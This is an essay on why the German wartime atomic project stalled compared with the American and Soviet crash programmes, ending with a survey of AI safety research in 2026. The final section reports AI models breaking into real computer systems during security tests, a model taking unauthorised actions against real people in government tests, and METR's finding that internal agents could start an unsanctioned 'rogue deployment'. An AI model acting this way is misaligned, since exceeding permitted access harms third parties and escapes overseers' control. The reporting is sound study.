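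The question is still disputed. In *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, McCauley (2024) re-examines the 1939 report and argues that the people debating Heisenberg have misunderstood it.

### Mistakes that nobody corrected

From December 1939 until the end of the war, Heisenberg believed that a reactor would settle at a safe temperature by itself. Popp and de Klerk call this a rather obvious mistake. Besides the error about where neutrons slow down, the belief doesn't account for the extra uranium a working reactor must start with to make up for the nuclei it will use. Reactors have control rods to hold back that surplus.

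One explanation for the German scientists' failure to understand the bomb is that Heisenberg's reputation kept colleagues from questioning him, and he had little interest in going back over the theory. His confused picture of a bomb as an exploding reactor also stayed in the project's papers for years. Compton's committee in the United States corrected a similar mistake within about two months.

Heisenberg's colleagues did not defer to him on everything. Diebner built with cubes while Heisenberg preferred plates, Harteck never accepted that carbon was useless, and Bagge said at Farm Hall that he had built his isotope separator against Heisenberg's wishes. All three disputes were about things people could build and measure. But no pile ever ran hot enough to test whether it would stabilise itself, and nobody was doing experiments on a bomb, so on those two subjects his colleagues had only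 his word to rely on.

Few people could check what Heisenberg said. Popp and de Klerk write that he and a few trusted co-workers had a monopoly on talking about an explosive. Hahn had remembered the figure of 50 kilograms, apparently for years, but at Farm Hall he still had to ask Heisenberg, "How does the bomb explode?"

### The visit to Copenhagen

Much of the case for moral restraint rests on a conversation in September 1941, when Heisenberg visited his old teacher Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. Heisenberg told Gottstein in 1969 that he had wanted to ask whether physicists everywhere might agree not to build atomic bombs. Fearing the Gestapo, he spoke so guardedly that Bohr misunderstood him and broke off the conversation.

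Bohr remembered his meeting with Heisenberg very differently. In drafts of unsent letters, which his archive released in 2002, he recalled that Heisenberg was certain Germany would win the war. He had also gathered that Germany was working on atomic weapons under Heisenberg's leadership. The drafts date from at least sixteen years after the meeting, so they are no more reliable than Heisenberg's memory.

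Even if Heisenberg's version is right, his motive may not have been purely moral. His wife wrote that he was tormented by the thought that the United States might one day use atomic bombs against Germany. A ban on such bombs would have suited a country that did not expect to have them.

The one document from the time is a letter Heisenberg wrote to a friend on 1 October 1941, within weeks of the visit. He called using atomic energy for large-scale destruction "imagination run wild", though perhaps possible in the distant future. The letter supports the view that he thought a bomb was remote, but he could hardly have written anything else about a secret military project.

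Rosbaud told the Alsos mission in 1945 that Heisenberg belonged to a group that had written to colleagues abroad at the start of the war, promising to keep to basic research. Such a letter would be excellent evidence, but Popp and de Klerk report that it is not in the surviving papers of one recipient, the Dutch professor W. G. Burgers.

### How hard did they work?

Walker's claim that the scientists did as much as they could is hard to reconcile with the amount of other research they were doing. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many by leading members of the project. Heisenberg wrote three long papers on elementary particles and edited a book on cosmic rays.

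Foreign physicists made inferences from what the Germans published. According to Gottstein, Soviet scientists saw that the Americans most capable of building a bomb had all stopped publishing, while Heisenberg and his colleagues had published their book on cosmic rays. They concluded that any German work on a bomb was not occupying Heisenberg's group full-time. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to a security officer about a German paper on the half-life of uranium-238. He thought the paper suggested ignorance of a decisive point, unless it was a deliberate deception.

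Popp and de Klerk go too far when they say that the scientists avoided building a critical pile. That may be true of 1940, when Harteck got so little uranium, but not of the last winter of the war, when Heisenberg's group moved its pile across a collapsing country and rebuilt it in a cellar.

By then the project's leader, Gerlach, was approaching politicians. He told Hahn at Farm Hall that he had gone to an aide of Speer's and to Fritz Sauckel, a senior Nazi official. He said he had told Sauckel that a politician with a working reactor "can achieve anything he wants".

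Popp and de Klerk infer a strategy because all the oddities they found slowed the project. But they were looking for reasons it was slow, so they were bound to find mostly things that slowed it. A small project that no powerful person cared about would also have had few cyclotrons, little uranium and weak leadership. They concede that they cannot prove their interpretation.

### Claims of secret bomb tests

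A few writers believe that Germany got much further than this suggests, and even that it tested a nuclear weapon. The German historian Rainer Karlsch made the best-known case in *Hitlers Bombe* (2005), using documents from Moscow. The devices he describes would have worked by squeezing light nuclei until they fused, which Popp and colleagues dismiss in a line as impossible.

The Rider Institute (2024) has compiled newspaper reports from August 1945 that the Allies had won the race only narrowly. One from 9 August describes the capture near Kiel of "the largest heavy water plant in Germany", but Germany had no full-scale heavy-water plant at home. Journalists wrote such stories within days of Hiroshima, when hardly anyone knew what the Germans had done.

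The evidence against a German bomb test is strong. The Alsos mission seized about 400 secret reports, questioned the scientists and inspected their laboratories, and found no trace of even preliminary bomb development. The project had no critical pile to make plutonium and no plant to enrich uranium. A separate team could in theory have worked without the Uranium Club's knowledge, but it would have needed the same materials. At Farm Hall, Diebner and Gerlach, who had run the project for the army and the Reich Research Council, were as surprised by Hiroshima as everyone else there.

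### Can motive be separated from ignorance?

Powers argues that Heisenberg understood the bomb and kept that knowledge to himself, but the calculation on 6 August all but rules that out. Rose argues that Heisenberg wanted the bomb and could not grasp the physics, yet he grasped it within eight days once he had a reason to try. Walker can explain why Weizsäcker offered the army an explosive in 1940 and why somebody at the Berlin institute filed a patent a year later. He has more trouble explaining why Heisenberg refused Speer's cyclotrons and why nobody asked for more money or staff. The avoidance theory explains both of these well, but it does not easily explain the patent or Gerlach.

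Gottstein's account, combined with the judgement of Bernstein and Cassidy, fits the most facts. Heisenberg concluded in December 1939 that a bomb needed almost pure uranium-235, which nobody could make in quantity. After that, he had no practical reason to calculate how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. The conclusion also suited him, so he had no personal reason to question it, and no superior asked him to. This account doesn't explain why he didn't look again in the summer of 1940, when plutonium gave him a good reason to.

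The evidence does not show whether the German scientists held back. A physicist who did not want a bomb would have left plutonium alone, but so would one who thought the reactors to make it were many years away, and either would have left the same gap in the files. A wartime note in which someone began the calculation and then dropped it, or warned a colleague against it, could settle the question, but nobody has found one.

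Heisenberg himself may not have been able to separate his motives. In an interview in the 1960s, he said he had not wanted to get into "this bomb business", then added, "I wouldn't like to idealize this; we did it also for our personal safety."

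## What did fast progress require besides first-rate scientists?

A German physicist who badly wanted a bomb would still have needed government support, factories and many colleagues to build one. In *Getting even with Heisenberg*, a review of Rose's book, Landsman (2002) argues that Germany's lack of these mattered far more than Heisenberg's errors about the critical mass.

The American and Soviet projects both had excellent physicists for years before they moved fast. They sped up when the state gave one office high priority for materials and labour, and that office began each stage before finishing the previous one.

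### Landsman's four conditions

Landsman lists four things that the Manhattan Project had:

- a small group of physicists who pushed hard to get it started
- unconditional government support from a certain point on
- practically unlimited industry and labour
- an unprecedented concentration of brilliant scientists

Landsman thinks the project would have failed if any one of these conditions had been missing. He finds only the initial push in Germany, and he says it was much weaker than on the Allied side.

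Joos and Harteck both wrote to the German authorities in April 1939, six months before Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt. But nobody kept pressing once the army had taken over, whereas the Allied physicists did. In August 1941 Mark Oliphant, a physicist on Britain's MAUD Committee, flew to the United States to find out why the Americans had not reacted to its findings. He found that Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, had locked the MAUD report in a safe. Oliphant then went to Berkeley and won over Ernest Lawrence, who won over others.

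Landsman doubts that the German project could ever have had government support, because the scientists and the state distrusted each other. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg said that the state trusted the physicists so little that they would have struggled to get a large project approved even if they had wanted one.

Roosevelt's support for the American bomb project grew in steps, as each report gave him more reason to continue. On 9 October 1941 he agreed only to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. In June 1942 he approved a budget of about 90 million dollars, most of it for construction. Landsman dates American support to the October decision, and his wording makes it sound less conditional than it was.

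Landsman largely accepts Heisenberg's defence that wartime Germany could not have managed the industrial effort, and adds that the Allies would have bombed the plants. Germany could have found the money, as it did for the V-2, but it was short of refined uranium, safe sites and time.

Landsman is harshest about talent. He considers Harteck good but no match for Fermi, and thinks Bethe and Robert Serber, another Los Alamos theorist, outclassed Heisenberg and Weizsäcker. He thinks Hahn may have been the equal of the chemist Seaborg, but that the Germans had no equal to John von Neumann, the mathematician he credits with working out how to make a plutonium bomb explode. Harteck complained after the war that the project had been led by a man who had "never run an experiment" in his life.

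These judgements are fair but incomplete, because the four conditions affected one another. Los Alamos could gather so many good people because the US government was already paying for it and could release them from other war work. Germany drafted some of its younger uranium physicists into the armed forces. Its relative lack of talent was therefore partly a result of weaker government support.

### The same physicists on a small budget

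The early American project is a useful test of whether good scientists were enough, because it had several of the same scientists as the later one but very little money. Fermi and Szilard were working on chain reactions at Columbia in 1939. According to Reed, the navy contributed $1,500 that March. Between autumn 1940 and the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government awarded contracts worth about $300,000. In June 1941 Briggs asked for $583,000 for six months' work, but the committee above him allotted $241,000.

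The German project cost about 10 million marks over six years, or between 330,000 and 670,000 dollars a year, depending on the exchange rate. Until the end of 1941, the American project was no larger than the German one and not much faster. Fermi had no pile with a net gain of neutrons, although Seaborg's group had made plutonium with a cyclotron that Berkeley already owned.

In November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that an all-out effort could produce bombs within three or four years. On 20 December, two weeks after taking charge of the reactor work, Arthur Compton set dates for its main stages.

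| Stage | Compton's target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | 1 October 1942 | 2 December 1942 |
| Pilot plant for plutonium | 1 October 1943 | November 1943 |
| Usable amounts of plutonium | 31 December 1944 | early 1945 |

Each stage came only one or two months late, even though the planners drew up the schedule before any pile had worked. The academy committee estimated a cost of 80 to 130 million dollars, but the project cost about 2 billion. It stayed close to schedule partly because the government kept paying when costs exceeded the estimate.

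### One office that could decide

This speed required more than money. The army began to take over in June 1942 and put Colonel James Marshall in charge. Marshall got the project a priority rating of AA-3, the same as an ordinary TNT plant in Pennsylvania. He also put off buying the Tennessee site for the production plants because he wanted to see the results of reactor experiments first.

By September his superiors had lost patience and appointed Leslie Groves over him. As Reed describes, Groves had been overseeing all the army's construction in the United States, including the Pentagon, and knew which contractors could build large plants. On 19 September he asked the head of the War Production Board for authority to use AAA, the emergency rating. He refused until Groves threatened to go to the president. Ten days later the War Department approved the purchase of the Tennessee site.

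Groves had the same physics, the same scientists and nearly the same budget as Marshall had in August, but unlike Marshall, he was willing to commit the project before the results were in. His authority still had limits. The AAA priority rating was too high for routine orders, and he did not get the AA-1 rating he needed for those until July 1944.

Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, describes the effort as a combination of science, industry and military coordination that created a new industry unusually quickly. Industry contributed to the design as well as supplying labour and steel. DuPont, which built and ran the Hanford reactors, gave them room for about 2,000 fuel tubes, although the physicists' design needed only about 1,500. When the first reactor started in September 1944, the chain reaction died away within a day because xenon-135, a fission product, absorbed neutrons far more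 strongly than anyone had expected. The operators overcame this by loading the extra tubes. Without them, DuPont would have had to rebuild the reactor or run it at low power.

This kind of caution comes from building chemical plants, and the German project had almost nobody with that experience.

### Several methods at once

By the spring of 1942 the Americans had five possible ways to make bomb material. They could enrich uranium with magnets, centrifuges, or diffusion through porous membranes, or breed plutonium in reactors moderated by graphite or heavy water. Nobody knew which would work. The committee in charge recommended pursuing all five, and Roosevelt approved the plan in June.

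Pursuing several methods at once would only have added expense if nobody had dropped the weaker ones. The Manhattan Project gave up the centrifuge and kept heavy water as a backup to graphite. It also returned to thermal diffusion, which it had passed over but the navy had been developing. In 1944 Groves built a thermal diffusion plant to partially enrich uranium before it went to the better processes.

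The bomb design also needed a second option. Los Alamos first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 its physicists found that plutonium from a reactor contained too much plutonium-240 for a gun to be fast enough. The alternative was implosion, which meant squeezing the plutonium with explosives. A small group had already been working on it as a low-priority fallback. Los Alamos reorganised around implosion and tested the bomb about a year later.

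Germany had rival methods as well, but nobody with authority compared the results and moved the materials to the better one.

### Building before the science was settled

The Manhattan Project saved the most time by overlapping stages. The War Department approved the Tennessee site in September 1942 and the Los Alamos site in November, before Fermi's pile went critical in December. In February 1943, the government began to acquire land for the full-scale reactors at Hanford, and DuPont started building X-10, the pilot reactor in Tennessee. Work on the first Hanford reactor was already under way when X-10 started up in November.

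If Groves had waited for the X-10 reactor before acquiring the Hanford land, and every other step had taken the same time, the plutonium bomb would have come nine months later, in the spring of 1946.

Because the stages of the Manhattan Project overlapped, engineers had to design factories for plutonium when hardly any of it existed. By December 1943 the project had made only two milligrams. Estimates of how much a bomb needed were so rough that Groves compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests.

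The Army Ordnance Office in Berlin did the opposite and put off work on an explosive until it had a self-sustaining pile. That was sensible for a project with seventy scientists, but even if a pile had succeeded in 1943, the project would still have had to start every later stage.

### Nikolaus Riehl under two governments

The career of the chemist Nikolaus Riehl may be the best comparison between the German project and a crash programme. He directed the work at Auer, the company that refined uranium for the Uranverein, and from 1945 he did the same job in the Soviet Union.

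Riehl was born in St Petersburg and spoke fluent Russian. In mid-May 1945, two Soviet physicists in the uniforms of secret-police colonels found him in a village west of Berlin and asked him to join them for a few days of talks. He remained under Soviet control for ten years. The CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* cites a British intelligence report from June 1945 that he had left with six colleagues who had made uranium metal with him.

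Accounts differ about how willing Riehl was to work on the Soviet project. CIA's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* describes him as volunteering with his whole research team. The summary of Walker's 1984 interview, *Nikolaus Riehl*, puts the word "invitation" in quotation marks. It is hard to accept that he volunteered, because, as Oleynikov (2000) points out in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, Riehl had gone west hoping to meet British or American troops and knew soldiers could come for him and his family if he refused.

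Soviet troops stripped the Auer works of everything they could remove and shipped it east. After Hiroshima, the Soviet authorities chose a disused munitions factory at Elektrostal, near Moscow, as the new uranium plant. Riehl had only 14 German specialists there, but he could get what he asked for. When a large vacuum furnace went missing, he complained to Avraamy Zavenyagin, the secret-police general who supervised the Germans. Zavenyagin learned by telephone that it had gone to Siberia by mistake, and a cargo plane brought it back within two days.

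Riehl's group began with the process it had used in Germany and then improved it in three ways. Auer had purified uranium by repeatedly crystallising its salts, which was slow. Riehl read in the official American account, published in August 1945, that ether could be used instead. Ether dissolves uranium nitrate and leaves most of the impurities in the water. Two of his colleagues worked out the details, ordered ceramic equipment from Germany, and had the process ready by June 1946.

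The group also began making the metal from uranium tetrafluoride instead of uranium oxide. A Soviet scientist suggested the change without giving a source, and Riehl assumed the idea came from spies. Oleynikov reports a competing claim that a Moscow institute had tried the method in 1944. Finally, a Soviet factory supplied a better furnace for melting the metal.

Both versions of the process needed calcium to strip the oxygen or fluorine from the uranium, and the Soviet Union had no plant to make it. Aircraft brought calcium from Bitterfeld in eastern Germany between November 1945 and September 1946.

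The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, eighteen months after Riehl arrived. It held 46 tons of uranium, more than three times as much as all the metal Germany had made during the war, though the comparison is rough because some of that load may have been oxide. Germany had enough ore to make more, since 370 tonnes of Belgian oxide lay unused. Riehl had a better method by the time he worked for the Soviets, but he was also supplying an entire programme that needed the metal, whereas refining in Germany had been a minor contract for a small research project.

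### What made the Soviet project fast?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, almost exactly four years after making the project a top priority. Organisation was only one of several advantages the project gained at about the same time.

Captured uranium may have been the Soviet bomb project's most valuable gain from Germany. In May 1945 the physicist Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, had only seven tons of uranium oxide. Two of his colleagues, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany to look for more. Records at a Berlin factory showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons, so they had Soviet counter-intelligence arrest and interrogate the head of its Belgian office. He named a town called Neustadt. Germany had about twenty Neustadts, ten of them in the Soviet zone, and the physicists found the uranium in the tenth they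 searched, in barrels at a leather tannery.

Kurchatov later put the total haul at 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds. Oleynikov says this matches the two main finds, although the figures he gives for them add up to only a little over 200 tons. Even that amount would have filled the first Soviet reactor and supplied much of the 150 tons needed for the next. Given the Belgian connection, much of the haul was probably the oxide that the Uranverein had never used. According to Khariton, Kurchatov thought the haul saved the Soviet project a year.

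Riehl's group also saved time. The CIA's secret mid-1950s assessment, *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, judged that the Germans at Elektrostal had probably brought forward uranium metal production by 6 to 12 months. One cannot simply add this to Kurchatov's year, because the plant needed both the oxide and the people to refine it, and a delay in getting one could have overlapped with a delay in getting the other.

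The same assessment describes how the Soviet authorities ran parallel groups on the same problems, one with Germans and one without. The Soviet group saw the Germans' data, but the Germans seldom saw the Soviet group's. The Soviet project had at least as much duplication and secrecy as the Uranverein, but someone saw both sets of results and decided which to use.

Soviet physicists got the designs of an American reactor and the plutonium bomb through espionage. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* calls the first Soviet reactor and bomb almost exact copies of American ones. This must have saved a great deal of time, because Soviet scientists could skip most of the choices between methods that had cost the Americans so much money.

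But intelligence reports alone had not made the Soviet project fast. Kurchatov had read more than 200 of them by the time he set up his laboratory in April 1943. Two years later the laboratory had fewer than a hundred staff, and Soviet industry had made its first kilogram of uranium metal only in the autumn of 1944.

The Soviet project changed on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin's government created a special committee and a directorate to run it, with Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge. Hiroshima had removed the main reason for holding back, the fear of spending a fortune on something that might not work. Soviet officials could also infer from it that the stolen information was probably genuine. Something similar happened on a small scale at Farm Hall, where Heisenberg worked out a reasonable theory of the bomb within eight days of learning that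 one existed.

It is impossible to say exactly how much the new organisation contributed, because several events that would each have sped up the project came close together. The war in Europe ended in May, the uranium arrived over the next few weeks, and Hiroshima and the decree followed in August. Without them, excellent physicists with excellent intelligence reports had made slow progress for two years.

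The Soviet case also weakens one of Landsman's arguments. He points out that some German scientists feared being sent to a concentration camp if they promised a bomb and failed. Soviet scientists had at least as much to fear from Beria. When two Germans at a laboratory in Obninsk stopped work in protest in 1948, one of them received 25 years in the labour camps. Fear discouraged German physicists from proposing a bomb, but the Soviet state did not need a proposal because it had already decided to build one.

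### What could not be hurried

The American and Soviet projects took surprisingly similar times to complete the same stages. The table shows the number of months from the start of each project, taken as 6 December 1941, when the all-out American effort was announced, and the Soviet decree of August 1945.

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment to critical pile | 12 | 16 |
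| Critical pile to first large reactor | 22 | 18 |
| First large reactor to bomb test | 10 | 14 |

The United States took between 31 and 32 months to get from its first critical pile to its first bomb test, and the Soviet Union took 32. The similarity is partly luck, because Soviet builders had American designs but worked in a country in ruins, and the two may have roughly cancelled out. Still, the timings suggest that even a programme given top priority needed more than two and a half years after its first pile.

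Plutonium accounts for some of that time. How fast a reactor makes it depends on the reactor's power, and spending more money doesn't change that. The first large Soviet reactor had a design power of about 100 megawatts, the same as the hypothetical German one, so in theory it could make enough plutonium for a bomb in 80 days, but the Soviet bomb test came 14 months after the reactor started. New reactors break down, the uranium has to lose some of its radioactivity before chemists can process it, and a new chemical plant takes time to run properly. The 80-day estimate for Germany was therefore very generous.

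A rich government can shorten this wait by building more reactors, as the Americans did at Hanford, but it still has to build the first one before it can run it. Some research also had to wait until the necessary material existed. No amount of money in 1942 would have let Los Alamos measure the plutonium-240 in reactor plutonium before X-10 had produced some.

### Which conditions were necessary?

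Fast progress also seems to have required firm state support. Both successful projects moved slowly without it and sped up soon after they got it, and probably no one else could have paid for the plants or set aside the land.

A large industrial base also looks necessary, and Britain is the best evidence. In 1940 and 1941 its project was larger and more advanced than the American one, with a clear estimate and official backing. It then fell behind, and British officials concluded that they could not build a bomb on their own in time to affect the war in Europe. But industry did not have to be "practically unlimited". The Soviet Union was short of uranium, calcium and equipment in 1945, and it succeeded because the bomb had priority for the supplies available.

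It is harder to judge whether fast progress required such a concentration of brilliant scientists. The Soviet project managed with fewer, but it partly copied the American work. Doing the work for the first time may well take more talent than following plans, and only the Americans did it for the first time.

Pursuing rival methods at once saved time when nobody knew which would work. Soviet planners knew that plutonium worked, so they could put it first and let enrichment follow. Overlapping stages helped both the American and Soviet projects. A commission approved a site in the Urals for the Soviet plutonium works while the country's first reactor was still only a design. A country with no deadline could do without such overlap and finish later.

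*The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) suggests that fast progress also required a sense of urgency. It argues that the Germans lacked the Allied physicists' feeling that the survival of civilisation depended on them. Urgency had driven Szilard since 1939, but for more than two years it brought him only a few tons of graphite. It started to matter when people who controlled budgets felt it too.

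All these judgements rest on very few cases. Landsman gives no example of a project that met three of his conditions and failed because it lacked the fourth, and Germany is not one because it lacked several. Changes within a single country are better evidence, since the scientists stayed largely the same while the organisation changed. Even there, the war situation changed at about the same time, as the United States entered the war within a day of starting its all-out effort and the Soviet Union had just won a war when it started its own.

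## How fragmented is AI safety research in 2026?

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by escaping human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that some researchers and industry leaders think the danger is urgent enough to slow AI development soon, because progress seems to be accelerating and models have recently misbehaved in serious ways.

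Company teams, government institutes, non-profits and universities all do AI safety research, and nobody is in charge of all of it. They share funders, conferences and published papers. Their access to unreleased models and internal records is much less equal, because the companies hold these and decide what outsiders may see.

### How many people work on it?

The newest headcount, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical research and 500 on non-technical work in 2025. The comparable total for 2022 was 400, so the field grew by about 40 percent a year. At that rate it would have about 1,500 people in 2026, roughly twenty times as many as the Uranverein at its peak.

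The headcount covers people at safety organisations and probably misses many others who work on safety. At leading machine-learning conferences, safety papers made up 8.3 percent of those accepted so far in 2026, up from 0.3 percent in 2019. Only about one in six of these roughly 1,000 papers had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. These figures are rough too, because a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract. They also leave out the preprints, reports and blog posts where much safety research appears.

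The number of organisations is harder to determine. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists 129 actors and 18 research directions, but it covers the whole period from 2005 to June 2026, so 129 is not the number of groups working today.

### How much money do they have?

The best figures are for philanthropy. The table groups the estimates, in millions of dollars, from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest.

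| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Five smaller funders | 19 | at least 30 |
| Total | about 550 | about 1,800 |

Many of these numbers are best guesses. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving includes only its public grants, and the 2026 figure for Longview is double what it moved in the first half of the year. Some money appears twice because funders also give to each other. The numbers exclude government grants and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

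Spending on AI development is far larger than spending on safety. *Pre-TAI Capital Deployment* roughly estimates that the big technology companies committed 250 to 280 billion dollars to AI infrastructure in 2025, 450 to 500 times the philanthropic total for safety. The ratio exaggerates the gap in research effort, since most of the infrastructure money buys chips and buildings, many of which serve customers. But even a single company's plans far exceed the safety budget. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, puts its deals for computing power at 500 billion dollars. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's head, replied that such deals were ordinary business.

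A better comparison would be the share of each company's computing power that goes to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes 5 percent in a worked example, which is not a measured figure. In one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers, but those uses include more than safety research. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years.

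### Who can see what?

Safety teams inside the companies have the best access, though they must compete for chips. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use.

AI companies also hold the records. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. No outside group could have done this alone. But staff found the missed transcripts only because they were gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates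 advanced AI models, so even a well-equipped company benefited from reporting to an outsider.

Government institutes can sometimes test models in forms the public never gets. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic analysed those runs in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

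Non-profits depend on the access companies agree to give them. METR has received model access and tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In October 2026, Anthropic also gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

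University researchers usually have much less data on how people use AI. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) proposes that non-profits arrange data-sharing so that academics can study this use on a large scale, under independent ethical oversight.

### What METR learned about Anthropic

A METR review published on 20 October 2026 shows how limited access can affect a conclusion. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

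Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples in the internal version that researchers with only the public version could not see.

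Even with deeper access, METR could not publish all the evidence it saw. For its next assessment, it saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

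Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence was that it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable worry for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but without the evidence, other safety researchers have to take METR's word on the most important points. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them does not show how much the extra access changed METR's judgement.

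METR also restricts information internally. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the staff evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and everyone else knows the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". This protects the companies' secrets and presumably keeps them willing to share, but it makes it harder for METR to combine what its teams know.

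Some critics doubt that METR can be an effective check on Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Part of Anthropic's answer, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to use more than one evaluator. The company was already working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to others.

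### What connects the groups?

Money is probably the strongest link. Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70 percent of the philanthropic total for 2025, so its staff can see a large part of the field and influence what gets done. The large funders also support the same groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main backers of FAR.AI, a non-profit research group.

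Governments also run joint programmes. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international coalition that funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. Canada joined with four projects, each eligible for up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

Researchers meet at conferences such as ILIAD, which covers mathematical approaches, and at FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also lists MATS and SPAR, two programmes that pair newcomers with experienced mentors. METR works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges treats this as a reason to doubt METR's independence, but sharing a centre must also make it easier for researchers to talk.

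Rival companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications. Cotra writes that sharing work privately is socially and legally difficult, and that attempts at a private programme between companies have run into trouble. Company researchers therefore read one another's papers and risk reports for practical methods, but these documents often lack the detail needed to copy a method and check that it works.

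In early 2026, METR organised the closest thing to a common test. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to stop.

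In this test, one group reviewed evidence from four competitors on such terms for the first time, but the terms were generous to the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between them, so readers cannot easily tell whose safeguards worked best or which ones the others should copy.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call, promising a common framework for evaluating the most capable models. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results.

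Their promise on incidents is weaker. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) describes rapid alert systems as "essential" and commits the signers to early warning. But the signers only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for companies and governments to tell each other about serious incidents, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The Call did not itself set up an alert system.

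Reports differ on who signed the agreement. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), citing the Canadian government, lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups, and adds that others can still join. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists, while the United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks teeth.

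### Is there duplicated or neglected work?

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often AI safety groups repeat each other's work. The closest evidence concerns benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018. Only seven had become popular, and nobody seemed to be maintaining the code for 137 of them.

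Solanke also found that benchmarks use the same names for different measurements. A "safety score" can measure how well a model withholds forbidden information in one test and how safe its medical answers are in another. This makes results hard to combine, but it does not prove duplication, because the 195 benchmarks could each be testing something different.

Benchmarks with similar aims can disagree. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how four of them ranked models for safety. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10, where 1 means all the rankings match. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so there was no sign of agreement. Four benchmarks make a small test, but the result suggests that a company could make its model look safer or less safe by choosing a different benchmark.

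The evidence of neglect is also indirect. Of the 195 benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue, 165 are only in English. Since 2019, about 660 conference papers have dealt with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and only nine with control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is untrustworthy. Some of this imbalance may come from where people publish, since a topic that is rare at conferences may be common in company reports and preprints.

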